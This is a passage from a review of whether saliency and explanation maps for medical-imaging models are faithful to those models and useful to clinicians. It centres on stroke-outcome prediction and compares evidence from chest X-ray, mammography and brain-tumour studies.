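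The idea is reasonable, but the second study does little to support it. A network that predicts perfectly for its training patients but fails on others has learned to tell those 18 people apart. Ventricle shape helps with that whether or not it is related to recovery. Zihni and colleagues acknowledge part of this, since they interpret the highlighted regions as driving the prediction, not as signs of a good or bad outcome. They left the effects of age, ventricle size and brain volume to later work.

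The 2021 maps were still useful to the developers. Without them, an AUC of 0.92 might have seemed like evidence that a network can predict a patient's outcome from the infarct. The maps gave good reason to doubt that interpretation, but neither study confirmed a cause.

### Frontal regions and age

The Zurich group came to the same suspicion about age, with more patients and a better comparison. Brändli and colleagues used diffusion scans from 407 patients, all taken within three days of the first symptoms. Of these, 295 had an ischaemic stroke and 112 had a transient ischaemic attack, in which the symptoms pass and the scan often shows no injury. A model using only the scans had an AUC of 0.714.

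They averaged the maps of all the patients for whom this model predicted an unfavourable outcome, and the frontal lobe stood out. Since age-related shrinkage is often most visible in the frontal and temporal cortex, they supposed that the network was using the frontal lobe to estimate age. The frontal highlight was gone in a second model, which used clinical data as well as the scan. This model would not have to estimate age from the scan if the clinical data already included it.

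This comparison is more informative than a single map because it could have contradicted the hypothesis. If the frontal highlight had remained, age would have been a poor explanation for it. Brändli and colleagues attribute the change to age, but their experiment can't isolate age because they entered all the clinical variables together, including sex, NIHSS, earlier strokes, high blood pressure and disability before the stroke. Prior disability may accompany brain shrinkage at any given age, so it could also have made the frontal lobe redundant.

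Averaging complicates the comparison further, because each average map covers only the patients for whom that model predicted a poor outcome, and the two groups weren't identical. Some of the difference between the maps may therefore come from differences between the patients. Clinical data can also dim a Grad-CAM map directly, through the factor p(1 − p). A cleaner experiment would add age alone, then all the other variables without age, and compare maps of the same patients each time.

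Members of the group have since measured what the maps pointed to. In a 2026 abstract in the *European Stroke Journal*, Baazaoui, Bühler and Deseö report on 1,024 patients from two collections of stroke images. Their CNN predicted three-month outcomes from diffusion scans with an AUC of 0.72. Grad-CAM suggested three features: brain volume relative to the space inside the skull, infarct volume, and the volume of white matter hyperintensities, which are bright patches deep in the brain that come with age and disease of the small blood vessels. A logistic regression using hyperintensity volume alone predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.71.

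The best use of explanation maps in stroke-outcome research so far has been to identify a single measurement that a radiologist would recognise and that predicted outcomes about as well as the whole network. Once the measurement is identified, the map is no longer necessary. The measurement is a volume in millilitres, so a clinician can compare it with what is normal for the patient's age and see its weight in a formula, which isn't possible with a red area on a map.

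It remains unproven that the network relies on these hyperintensities. Two models can have nearly the same AUC and still be right about different patients. The evidence would be much stronger if the network's predictions closely followed hyperintensity volume from patient to patient, and stronger still if the network could hardly rank patients with similar volumes. Baazaoui and colleagues describe the hyperintensities as a marker of biological brain age or frailty, so it is still unclear how much information they add beyond the patient's recorded age.

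### What is left for the image to explain

In the Zurich study of 407 patients, clinical data alone gave an AUC of 0.809, and adding the scan gave 0.812. The difference is negligible, since the 95% interval around the second figure runs from 0.752 to 0.868. Adding the scan made the predicted probabilities slightly worse as measured by negative log-likelihood, which is the average penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happened. The penalty is 0.22 for an outcome the model gave an 80% chance and 1.61 for one it gave a 20% chance. The average rose from 0.368 to 0.384 with the scan, a difference that is also well within the uncertainty.

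The image branch moves every patient's forecast up or down, but across the 407 patients these adjustments didn't make the forecasts detectably better. Even a faithful map of the branch would therefore explain changes that have no demonstrated value. If the branch raised one patient's predicted risk from 30% to 45%, the map would show the clinician which parts of the scan caused the rise, but not whether 45% was the better forecast.

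The AUCs also fit a more favourable explanation. Because the researchers trained the two branches together, the image branch may provide some information that the clinical variables would otherwise have provided. For example, it might measure the size of the infarct, which overlaps with the information in the NIHSS. The map would then show real evidence, but evidence that the clinician already had from examining the patient.

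When Herzog and colleagues analysed the MR CLEAN trial in 2025, the strongest clinical predictor was disability before the stroke, which is hardly visible on a scan. A scan may show old damage, but it doesn't show whether someone already needed help with tasks such as dressing.

In a small study by Raeisadigh and colleagues, a convincing map came from image features that added little predictive value. The researchers showed where one learned feature responded on FLAIR scans, a type of MRI that suppresses the signal from fluid so that damaged tissue stands out. In the patients they illustrated, the response lay over visibly damaged tissue. But adding only the learned FLAIR features to the clinical data did not improve prediction (the AUC was 0.889). The model reached its best AUC only when they also added measurements of the infarct from the ADC map, which hadn't improved prediction when added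 to the clinical data alone. With so few patients, a gain that appears only when both are added could easily be due to chance. The researchers warn against reading the maps as evidence that the highlighted regions cause the outcome.

### Dark maps and wrong forecasts

Brändli and colleagues' second claim matters more at the bedside. They say that some patterns in the maps can indicate a false prediction. They plotted all the Grad-CAM maps of the combined model together using t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar images close together. Maps with colour over the whole brain and the stroke were in one corner. The model had usually predicted a favourable outcome for these patients, and it was usually right. Dark maps were in the opposite corner. Most came from patients with a transient attack and no visible injury, or from patients whose stroke appeared as a large, blurred white area. The model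 had predicted an unfavourable outcome for them, often wrongly.

A clinician could use such a pattern as a warning if it proved reliable, but the model's overall error rates already explain much of it. The model correctly identified 64% of the 75 patients with an unfavourable outcome and 79.5% of the 332 with a favourable one. As a result, 68 of its 116 unfavourable predictions (59%) were wrong, whatever the map looked like, while 264 of its 291 favourable predictions (91%) were right.

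Unfavourable predictions with dark maps would therefore often be wrong even if the darkness meant nothing. The pattern would be informative only if these predictions were wrong clearly more often than 59% of the time, and the paper doesn't report how often they were wrong. The researchers also found the pattern in patients whose outcomes they already knew. A proper test, which they haven't done, would define "dark" in advance and count the errors in new patients.

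The two kinds of dark map probably also need different responses, rather than a general rule to distrust dark maps. When a transient attack has left no visible injury, an unfavourable prediction presumably comes mainly from the clinical data, so a neurologist could reasonably ask whether those data justify it. In the patient with a large, blurred stroke, the injury is visible, so the lack of colour suggests that the network has trouble with that kind of image.

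### Retraining on the highlighted regions

Researchers can test an explanation by using it to build something. White and colleagues did this with their language predictions for 758 English-speaking stroke survivors in PLORAS. About a third of the survivors scored in the range of aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The researchers divided the survivors into five groups with a similar mix of severity, recovery time, infarct size and language scores. They used four for development and held out the fifth for the final test.

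They first trained a network on whole scans and computed how important each brain region was to 100 of its predictions. The 12 regions with the highest average scores were all in the left hemisphere, where most people's language areas are. The left superior temporal gyrus scored highest, followed by the middle temporal gyrus and part of the inferior frontal gyrus. The list is similar to the one a neurologist would give of regions that matter for speech.

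White and colleagues then cut the top-ranked regions out of each scan, laid them side by side in a new image and trained a new network on these images. In the best version, they also drew the clinical data into the image as symbols. The size of a pentagon showed the size of the infarct in the left hemisphere, the brightness of a pie slice showed the time since the stroke, and other shapes showed how badly speech was affected at first. They used cross-validation within the four development groups to choose how many regions to keep, which was eight without the symbols and seven with them.

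The table shows balanced accuracy on the locked group, which is the average of the shares of aphasic and non-aphasic survivors whom a model classifies correctly. A model that classified everyone as non-aphasic would score 0.5.

| Information | Whole scan | Chosen regions | No scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.807 | 0.811 | – |
| Images and clinical data | 0.829 | 0.854 | – |
| Clinical data and infarct size, logistic regression | – | – | 0.813 |

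The best network scored 0.854 against 0.813 for logistic regression, a difference that White and colleagues found statistically significant. The gap in ordinary accuracy was smaller, at 86.6% against 84.7%, or about three survivors in a test group of roughly 150. The comparison with logistic regression also combines the effect of the choice of regions with the effect of everything else the network adds. Comparing the first two columns is a fairer test of the regions because the network design is the same in both. The gain there is 0.025 with the clinical symbols and 0.004 without them.

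Even a small gain of this kind is better evidence than a plausible list of regions, because the test could have failed. The new network left out more than 100 of the 116 regions, so if the importance scores had picked regions with little information about language, it should have done clearly worse on survivors it wasn't trained on. A list can look right because the method works, or because the patients used as the contrast happened to have damage in the language areas.

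*The challenge of long-term stroke outcome prediction* (Sperber, Gallucci and colleagues, 2025) points out that a statistical link between a brain region and an outcome doesn't mean the region predicts that outcome well for individual patients. Suppose, as an invented example, that a region is damaged in 30% of patients who do badly and 20% of those who do well. With 500 patients in each group, the link would be beyond reasonable doubt. But a forecast based on that region would catch only 30% of the bad outcomes and correctly identify 80% of the good ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.55. A map that highlighted the region would reflect a real link but be nearly useless for predicting an individual patient's outcome.

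The test by White and colleagues also has gaps. The chosen regions kept their full resolution, whereas the whole scans had to be shrunk to fit the network, so some of the gain may come from sharper images. The researchers didn't report a control with other left-hemisphere regions, such as seven picked at random. Such a control would be informative because one stroke usually damages several neighbouring regions, and many different selections might do equally well. The researchers also expected the network to detect the symbols so much more easily than brain damage that the symbols would dominate its predictions. They acknowledge that the study doesn't explain how the classifier used the regions.

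A larger limitation for clinicians in acute stroke units is that the scans were taken on research scanners, almost four years after the stroke on average. The network's task was closer to estimating a survivor's current language ability from an old lesion than to making an early forecast. The study supports using retraining to check a region's importance, but the regions it identified may not matter for the mRS, which reflects walking and self-care as well as speech.

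### Taking the infarct out

A map that highlights tissue outside the infarct reveals a fault in the model if that tissue has no bearing on recovery. In *Both Infarcted and Noninfarcted Brain Regions Contribute to Deep Learning–Based MRI Prediction* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested that premise without using maps. They took diffusion scans of 449 patients, made one to seven days after the stroke, and trained separate models on different parts of the data. The table gives each model's mean error in predicting the three-month mRS.

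| What the model received | Mean error in mRS points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Whole brain | 1.07 (0.99–1.16) |
| Infarct only, with its original brightness | 1.21 (1.11–1.30) |
| Infarct only, as a plain shape in its place | 1.25 (1.15–1.34) |
| Brain with the infarct removed | 1.35 (1.24–1.45) |
| Infarct volume only | 1.51 (1.40–1.61) |

A model given only the brain tissue outside the infarct predicted disability better than one given only the infarct's volume. Adding the rest of the brain to the infarct also reduced the error, from 1.21 to 1.07. The AUC for distinguishing favourable from unfavourable outcomes was 0.68 with infarct volume and 0.86 with the whole brain. The infarct still matters, since its position and shape alone gave a lower error than all the remaining tissue, although the intervals overlap.

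Each model in this design was trained and tested on the same kind of altered image. This avoids a problem with occlusion, which tests a trained network on images unlike those it learned from. However, the experiment measures what information the tissue contains, and a particular network trained on whole scans may or may not use that information.

The gaps left by removing infarcts don't seem to have revealed much about the infarcts' size and position. If they had, the model given only the healthy tissue would also have had the infarct's shape, and should have done at least as well as the model given the shape alone. Its error was higher, at 1.35 against 1.25. Swelling that pushes on the neighbouring tissue could still have provided some information about the infarct.

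Liu and colleagues suggest that the rest of the brain acts as a proxy for general brain health and resilience. That agrees with the hyperintensities in Zurich and makes the frontal highlights there look less like a mistake. But a neurologist might not learn anything new from a map of this tissue. The models in Liu's comparison used images without the patient's age or earlier disability, and in Zurich the scan gave almost no advantage once clinical data were available. Healthy-looking tissue may be informative mainly when a model isn't given the patient's age.

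Research on language after stroke offers further support. In *Distinct brain morphometry patterns revealed by deep learning*, Teghipco, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2024) trained CNNs to recognise severe aphasia in 231 people, on average about three years after a left-sided stroke. Saliency maps showed that the CNNs used tissue outside the infarct in both hemispheres. Support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, relied on the area around the infarct. The CNNs were more accurate on people not included in training, and the simpler classifiers matched that accuracy only when the researchers gave them the features the CNNs had learned.

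A scanner fault is also a less likely explanation in this study because the networks received labels instead of raw images. Each point on the scan was labelled as infarct, grey matter, white matter or fluid, so a difference in brightness between two scanners could affect the result only if it changed the labels. But Teghipco and colleagues measured language within ten days of the scan, so their study, like the PLORAS study, concerns a present condition. It can't show that the same tissue predicts the course of a fresh stroke.

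### No outline to compare with

When a model detects strokes, researchers can compare its maps with a radiologist's outline of the infarct. No one can draw a similar outline of the part of a scan that determines whether a patient will live independently three months later, because that depends on the infarct, the condition of the rest of the brain, treatment and events that haven't happened yet.

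Some researchers judge maps by whether they highlight the infarct anyway. *Multimodal deep learning outperforms clinical and brain region models* presents a model that predicts pneumonia after a stroke. The model's Grad-CAM maps concentrated on the infarct and its surroundings, which the paper treats as evidence that the model focuses on relevant areas. That standard would reject the best model in Liu's comparison for every patient in whom it used the rest of the brain, but accept the worst of the five, which used only the infarct's volume.

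A few locations are still clearly wrong, such as the empty background or a label printed in the corner of the image, because no forecast should depend on them. Locations inside the head are much harder to judge. Zihni and colleagues first read colour at the front edge of the brain as a scanner artefact and a year later as a possible sign of age, while Brändli and colleagues attributed frontal colour to age from the start. A neurologist who sees the same colour on a patient's map can't tell from its position whether the network has detected brain shrinkage, which bears on recovery, or movement during the scan.

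## Do explanation maps reflect what the model uses?

The debate over frontal colour assumes that the map shows what the network used. If the map is unfaithful, the colour may have nothing to do with age or movement. Researchers can't check this by looking at the map, because nobody knows in advance what the network used. They change something whose effect on a faithful map they can predict. They scramble the network's weights, retrain it, delete the highlighted pixels or plant a shortcut in the training images.

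### Scrambling the weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that explains its predictions should change completely when the weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on networks that classify everyday images. They randomised one layer after another, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. Grad-CAM maps changed, as did plain gradient maps, which colour each pixel by how strongly a tiny change in it would affect the score. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model.

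Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. After scrambling, the signs in its map became random, but the outline of a photographed bird was still visible. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the outline to the multiplication, which copies the image's own structure into the map. For example, if a fresh infarct had a brightness of 10 on DWI and healthy tissue had 2, random gradients of similar size everywhere would still make the infarct's values about five times as large. On a display that ignores signs, a neurologist would see the infarct highlighted even though the network had learned nothing.

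Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights, so a map that coloured the pixels the network used least would also pass. Failing is also less decisive than it first seemed, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label.

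Results on medical images were similarly uneven. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on networks that detect pneumonia or pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. To pass, a map had to change at least as much after the network's weights were scrambled as maps of two different X-rays typically differ. Five methods failed for pneumothorax and two for pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed both times, and so did Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in the 2018 study. A method's result in one study therefore may not hold for a stroke model. The test takes little computation, and developers can run it on their own network.

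### Training the network again

Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice from different random starting points and measured how similar the two sets of maps were, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). For pneumothorax, the averages ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, while two networks trained directly to outline the pneumothorax reached 0.98. The pneumonia maps were more repeatable, with averages up to 0.84.

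XRAI, which colours whole regions instead of single pixels, was the most repeatable method both times, but it also failed the scrambling test both times. A map that depends mainly on the image will change little when the network is retrained, and an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, would get a perfect repeatability score of 1. Repeatability therefore counts in a map's favour only if the map also changes when the network's weights are scrambled.

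Repeatability can be poor even when the maps are faithful, because two networks may learn to rely on different features. Arun and colleagues accept that maps from different models need not agree. The practical consequence for a clinician is much the same whether the variation comes from the map or the network. If retraining the software would have moved the colour, its position depends more on that training run than on the patient.

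### Covering the lesion

Many evaluations test whether the map covers the abnormality a radiologist would point to. This test, called localisation, measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists drew reference outlines, and three others marked the same X-rays as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its hit rate (how often its strongest point fell inside the reference outline) was on average 29% lower than the radiologists'. It did worst on small and irregularly shaped findings, so it may also locate small strokes poorly.

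The network recognised support devices almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97, but Grad-CAM's strongest point landed on the device in only 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues give several possible reasons. The network may have used something other than the device, and the map correctly showed this. The network may instead have used the device while the map highlighted the wrong place. Or the network may have used something else and the map failed to show that too. The localisation score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

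Good localisation is just as ambiguous, because a map can match the infarct even when the model barely uses it. Suppose a hospital scans its sickest stroke patients on an older machine, and the network predicts a poor outcome from the slight grain in that machine's images. A method that multiplies gradients by brightness may still colour the infarct, so the map would match a radiologist's outline well. But because the network relies on the grain, replacing the infarct with healthy-looking tissue might lower the predicted risk only from 70% to 69%.

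Localisation scores also depend on how large lesions are and where they usually occur. Arun and colleagues averaged the radiologists' markings into a single map and used it for every patient. This map located pneumonia better than seven of the eight explanation methods, although it contained no information about the individual X-ray.

Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, corrects for this in an audit of 1,345 mammogram views with cancer. If E is the lesion's share of the map's total colour and A is its share of the breast's area, the score is

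lift = log₂ [(E/A) / ((1 − E)/(1 − A))]

with a small adjustment that keeps the score finite when the lesion gets no colour. A lesion that covers 2% of the breast and gets 10% of the colour scores about 2.4, which means that it has more than five times as much colour per pixel as the rest. If it covered 10% of the breast, the same share of the colour would score 0, the value for a uniform map. The highest possible score still rises as lesions shrink, so Jaheen also adjusts for lesion size when comparing groups of patients.

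The strongest point on the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of views of non-dense breasts and 44% of views of dense ones. Chance didn't explain the difference, but lesion type explained much of it, because dense breasts more often had calcifications, which all the methods located less well. Adjusting for lesion type, size and similar factors removed 81% of the gap in Grad-CAM's lift between dense and non-dense breasts.

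Jaheen then tested how much the classifiers relied on each lesion. The study filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compared the fall in the classifier's score with the fall after filling in same-shaped areas elsewhere in the breast. The classifiers relied less on lesions in dense breasts, so the explanation maps' poorer localisation there partly reflected how the classifiers behaved.

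The audit also tested faithfulness directly by removing the most strongly coloured pixels in one run and the least coloured in another. Removing the most coloured pixels lowered the score more in 94% to 99% of views, even though Grad-CAM's strongest point missed the cancer in about half the views. This is a modest standard, since the least coloured pixels may hardly matter to the classifier, but it shows that maps can do much better on faithfulness than on localisation.

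### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A full deletion test removes the image piece by piece, starting with the most strongly coloured part, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall faster than when the test removes pieces at random. The result is summarised by the area under the confidence curve, where a smaller area suggests a more faithful map.

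*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) examined how much this result depends on how the program removes a piece. The model was a vision transformer, a network that divides images into patches and calculates how strongly each patch should influence the others. It classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or cancer. The table gives the area under the curve for four ways of removing patches. In the last column, the program leaves the patch out of the transformer's calculation instead of painting over it.

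| Order of removal | Black | Image's lowest brightness | White | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM's map was clearly better than a random order with three of the four removal methods, but hardly better with black patches. Black was far outside the scans' brightness range, so black patches probably disrupted the prediction wherever they were. A researcher who had tried only black patches would have concluded that the map was nearly worthless.

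Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the test protocol, but their figures support a narrower claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, a method designed for transformers, had the two lowest areas in all four columns, and only the order between them changed. The protocol affected the margin over random removal much more than it affected the ranking. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in every column, even though it corrects Grad-CAM's averaging problem. The proof by Draelos and Carin covers CNNs with a single final layer, so it does not apply to this network, which was a transformer.

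Most stroke-outcome models are CNNs, which can't leave out a patch of the image. A deletion test on them has to replace the patch with something, so it has the same filling problem as occlusion. It also favours occlusion maps if it uses the same fill, because those maps already measure how the prediction changes when that fill covers each block.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by building a dataset in which they know what the network will use. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, did this for brain tumours, where doctors compare several types of MRI of the same patient. They generated artificial tumours whose shape matched the tumour's grade every time on a contrast-enhanced scan but only 70% of the time on a FLAIR scan. When the two scans disagreed, the trained network followed the contrast-enhanced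 scan 99% of the time. A faithful map should therefore colour the tumour on that scan.

The study tested 16 methods in this way and also ran a deletion test. Separately, six neurosurgeons (five residents and a fellow) rated how closely maps of real tumours matched their clinical judgment. The table shows results for five of the methods. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | Share of colour on the planted tumour | Deletion test, gain over random | Surgeons' rating (0–1) |
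|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| LIME | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.0 |

None of the 16 methods put even half its colour on the planted tumour. LIME did best in the deletion test but put only 5% of its colour on the tumour. The surgeons gave their highest rating to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of a scan, but it put only 3% of its colour on the tumour.

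The planted test may be too strict. The tumour's grade depended on whether its outline was round or irregular, so a faithful map might colour the edge and spill into the surrounding tissue, which would count as a miss. The surgeons' ratings are even weaker evidence, because they covered only two patients, one classified correctly and one incorrectly, and the surgeons agreed little more than expected by chance.

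The interviews and comments are more worrying for clinical use. Jin and colleagues observed that doctors tended to assume the map was completely faithful to the model and accept or reject the prediction based on whether the map looked plausible. Yet on the real scans, the scores for how well maps matched the tumour overlapped heavily between correct and incorrect predictions.

### A shortcut that nobody suspects

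Unlike Jin's team, a clinician usually doesn't know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks that estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays. In one version, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of every child who had not reached puberty. In others, they added stripes or blurred the background. They counted a network as relying on one of these shortcuts if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to the class it was linked to in training.

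The tests covered gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. On images with the tag, the maps coloured it, and their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81. But maps of a normal network that ignored the tag also coloured it, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, so colour on the tag was weak evidence that the network used it. On images without the tag, the maps had nothing to colour and gave users no clear sign of the fault. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even on blurred images.

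Differences between scanners often resemble the blur more than the tag, because they change the sharpness or noise of the whole image. Zihni and colleagues could suspect that a scanner fault caused the colour their maps showed at the brain's edge because they already knew how movement and eddy currents distort diffusion scans.

The 2022 study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a classifier with a shortcut was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps without any warning about shortcuts, so the maps raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the classifier. Only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. Its members knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV, which measures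 how sensitive a network is to a concept that the user names, such as stripes. TCAV can therefore test for a shortcut only if someone already suspects it.

Defenders of explanation maps can point to cases where maps exposed a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues note that LIME revealed a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Snow is easy to see and obviously not part of a wolf, so the example fits their finding that maps work best for visible shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is a more direct reply. It offers a common scale for how well different kinds of explanation can detect an unknown shortcut, and concludes that some may be effective. This is encouraging for developers, who can train a clean network and compare its explanations with those of a suspect one, but a clinician has only one map from one network and nothing to compare it with.

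Grad-CAM is the easiest method to defend. It passed the scrambling test in 2018 and again on both sets of chest X-rays, and it was one of the two best methods on breast MRI. But it put only 2% of its colour on Jin's planted tumours. Its record makes it a good candidate for a stroke model, but it still needs to be tested on that model.

### Which tests the stroke studies ran

The Zurich study of 407 patients came closest to a deletion test. *Explainability in mulimodal deep transformation models for stroke outcome prediction* (2025) reports that in this study, Grad-CAM and occlusion highlighted consistent regions. Because occlusion measures how the prediction changes when parts of the image are covered, this agreement is some evidence that Grad-CAM's regions influenced the model. A measured comparison with random regions for each patient would make that evidence stronger.

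The same group could also test repeatability with almost no extra work by comparing the maps from its model's five networks before averaging them. This would show how much the maps' colours depend on the training run.

White and colleagues tested their method, CLEAR Image, more thoroughly, though mostly outside stroke. In 2021, they used synthetic images whose causal structure they knew, and CLEAR Image recovered that structure and outperformed the other methods they tried. For the stroke scans, they had the program report the errors in its regression. Their retraining test showed that the highlighted regions contain information about language, but the original network may have used other regions that carry the same information.

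The remaining stroke studies offer less evidence. Raeisadigh and colleagues describe their activation maps as exploratory and show them for selected cases. Liu and colleagues' experiment didn't involve maps. None of these stroke-outcome studies appears to report a scrambling test, a deletion curve compared with random removal, or a planted shortcut.

Stroke researchers could run all three on scans they already have. For the planted shortcut, they could slightly blur the training scans of patients with an unfavourable outcome, check that the network had learned to rely on the blur, and show its maps to neurologists who didn't know about the blur. They could also use Jaheen's reliance test, replacing each infarct with tissue mirrored from the other side of the brain. If the predicted risk hardly changed in a patient whose map had highlighted the infarct, the map would be wrong about that patient,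 even if it looked sensible.

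## Does a plausible map mean that the prediction is right?

Even if a stroke model's maps passed all of these tests, its predictions could still be wrong. For example, a map may faithfully show that a large infarct led the model to predict an unfavourable outcome, and the patient may still recover.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, treats the two kinds of correctness as independent and warns that people can't tell them apart by looking at a map. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment with chest X-rays, three radiologists judged the AI's advice and its explanation separately. Yet five of the six neurosurgeons whom Jin and colleagues surveyed chose verifying the AI's decision as a reason to look at a map. Maps can serve this purpose only if plausible ones accompany right predictions more often than wrong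 ones.

### Tumours and knees

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls this property informative plausibility and tests it on MRI scans of brain tumours and knees. Its plausibility score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of a map's colour falls on the tumour or knee lesion, with more weight for the types of MRI that most affected the model's predictions. The score correlated moderately with neurosurgeons' ratings of the maps (0.59).

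For most of the 16 methods, right and wrong tumour predictions had similar scores. Guided Backpropagation's median score was 0.78 when the model was right and 0.76 when it was wrong, and Grad-CAM's was 0.04 in both cases. Occlusion showed the largest gap, 0.55 against 0.24, but the two groups overlapped heavily. On the knee scans, none of the 12 methods tested gave significantly higher scores to right predictions than to wrong ones.

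The occlusion result is the best evidence here for using maps as a check, but it has two weaknesses. High-grade tumours had higher scores than low-grade ones whether or not the model was right, so part of the gap could reflect the type of tumour. When Jin and colleagues analysed the two predicted grades separately, the gap remained only for high-grade predictions. Occlusion's scores also followed the model's predicted probability more closely than any other method's did, and a doctor can read that probability directly from the output.

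### Testing the maps at new hospitals

Chapagai and colleagues ran a much larger test. They trained a CNN and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on 25,554 other X-rays. These came from the NIH and from three hospitals that had supplied no training data, Stanford Hospital and two in Hanoi. The networks looked for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Each pairing of an X-ray with a finding counts as one decision, which gives 303,768 decisions per network.

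A network flags a finding when the probability it assigns exceeds a threshold chosen at the NIH. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site. The thresholds also worked poorly outside the NIH. The CNN detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lung tissue at the NIH but fewer than 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked patients with the condition well above the others. A reliable warning about individual errors would have been valuable at the new hospitals.

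To score each map, Chapagai and colleagues used anatomical enrichment, which is the share of the map's colour inside the chest divided by the chest's share of the image:

E = [Σ L(u) over R / Σ L(u) over Ω] / (|R| / |Ω|)

L(u) is the map's value at pixel u, R is the region around the lungs and heart, Ω is the whole image, and |R| and |Ω| are their areas. If R fills half the image and contains 80% of the colour, E is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. An evenly coloured map scores 1. Dividing by R's share of the image matters because hospitals frame their X-rays differently.

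The maps were only moderately good at locating disease. Across 520 findings at Stanford, the strongest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with the CNN and 38.1% with the transformer. Radiologists who marked the same findings scored 88.8%. The CNN's score rose to 68.7% on the outlined findings it had flagged, which suggests that its correct flags were often based on the disease itself.

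The harder task was to tell right flags from wrong ones. The table gives AUCs for this task, so 0.5 means a score is no better than guessing. The margin measures the model's confidence as the distance in log-odds between its probability and the threshold. A probability of 60% with a threshold of 30% gives a margin of 0.41 − (−0.85), or about 1.25. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector that already used the margin and how much the prediction changed when the program mirrored the X-ray.

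| Site and network | Margin | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, CNN | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| NIH, transformer | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Stanford, CNN | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Stanford, transformer | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi, CNN | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Hanoi, transformer | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment performed close to chance in every case except the CNN in Hanoi, where the margin still did better. Adding enrichment to the detector never helped by more than 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011. LIME and SHAP maps, which Chapagai and colleagues computed for up to 500 X-rays per site, gave no better results.

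### Why wrong predictions get normal maps

Unfaithful maps are unlikely to explain these results, because the Grad-CAM maps of both networks changed completely when Chapagai and colleagues scrambled the weights. A simpler explanation is that a confident false alarm needs strong evidence, and the network usually finds that evidence inside the chest, as it does for a correct flag. The CNN's map only rearranges the evidence that produced the score. Fewer than 3% of the CNN's flags had a map less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map would be.

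A false alarm may even come from a real abnormality that the network has misidentified. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, used Integrated Gradients to examine such errors on X-rays from the same Vietnamese collection. When the network predicted the wrong disease, its maps still concentrated on abnormal areas more than chance would explain. Similarly, in the eye-screening study *Development and evaluation of a deep learning system for screening*, the heatmaps of false positives highlighted abnormalities such as bleeding and breaks in the retina.

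A stroke model could make the same kind of mistake with an old scar. The map would colour the scar, and a neurologist would see that the tissue there was damaged. But if the patient had long since recovered from that injury, the scar would be a poor reason to predict dependence.

### A warning sign that reversed

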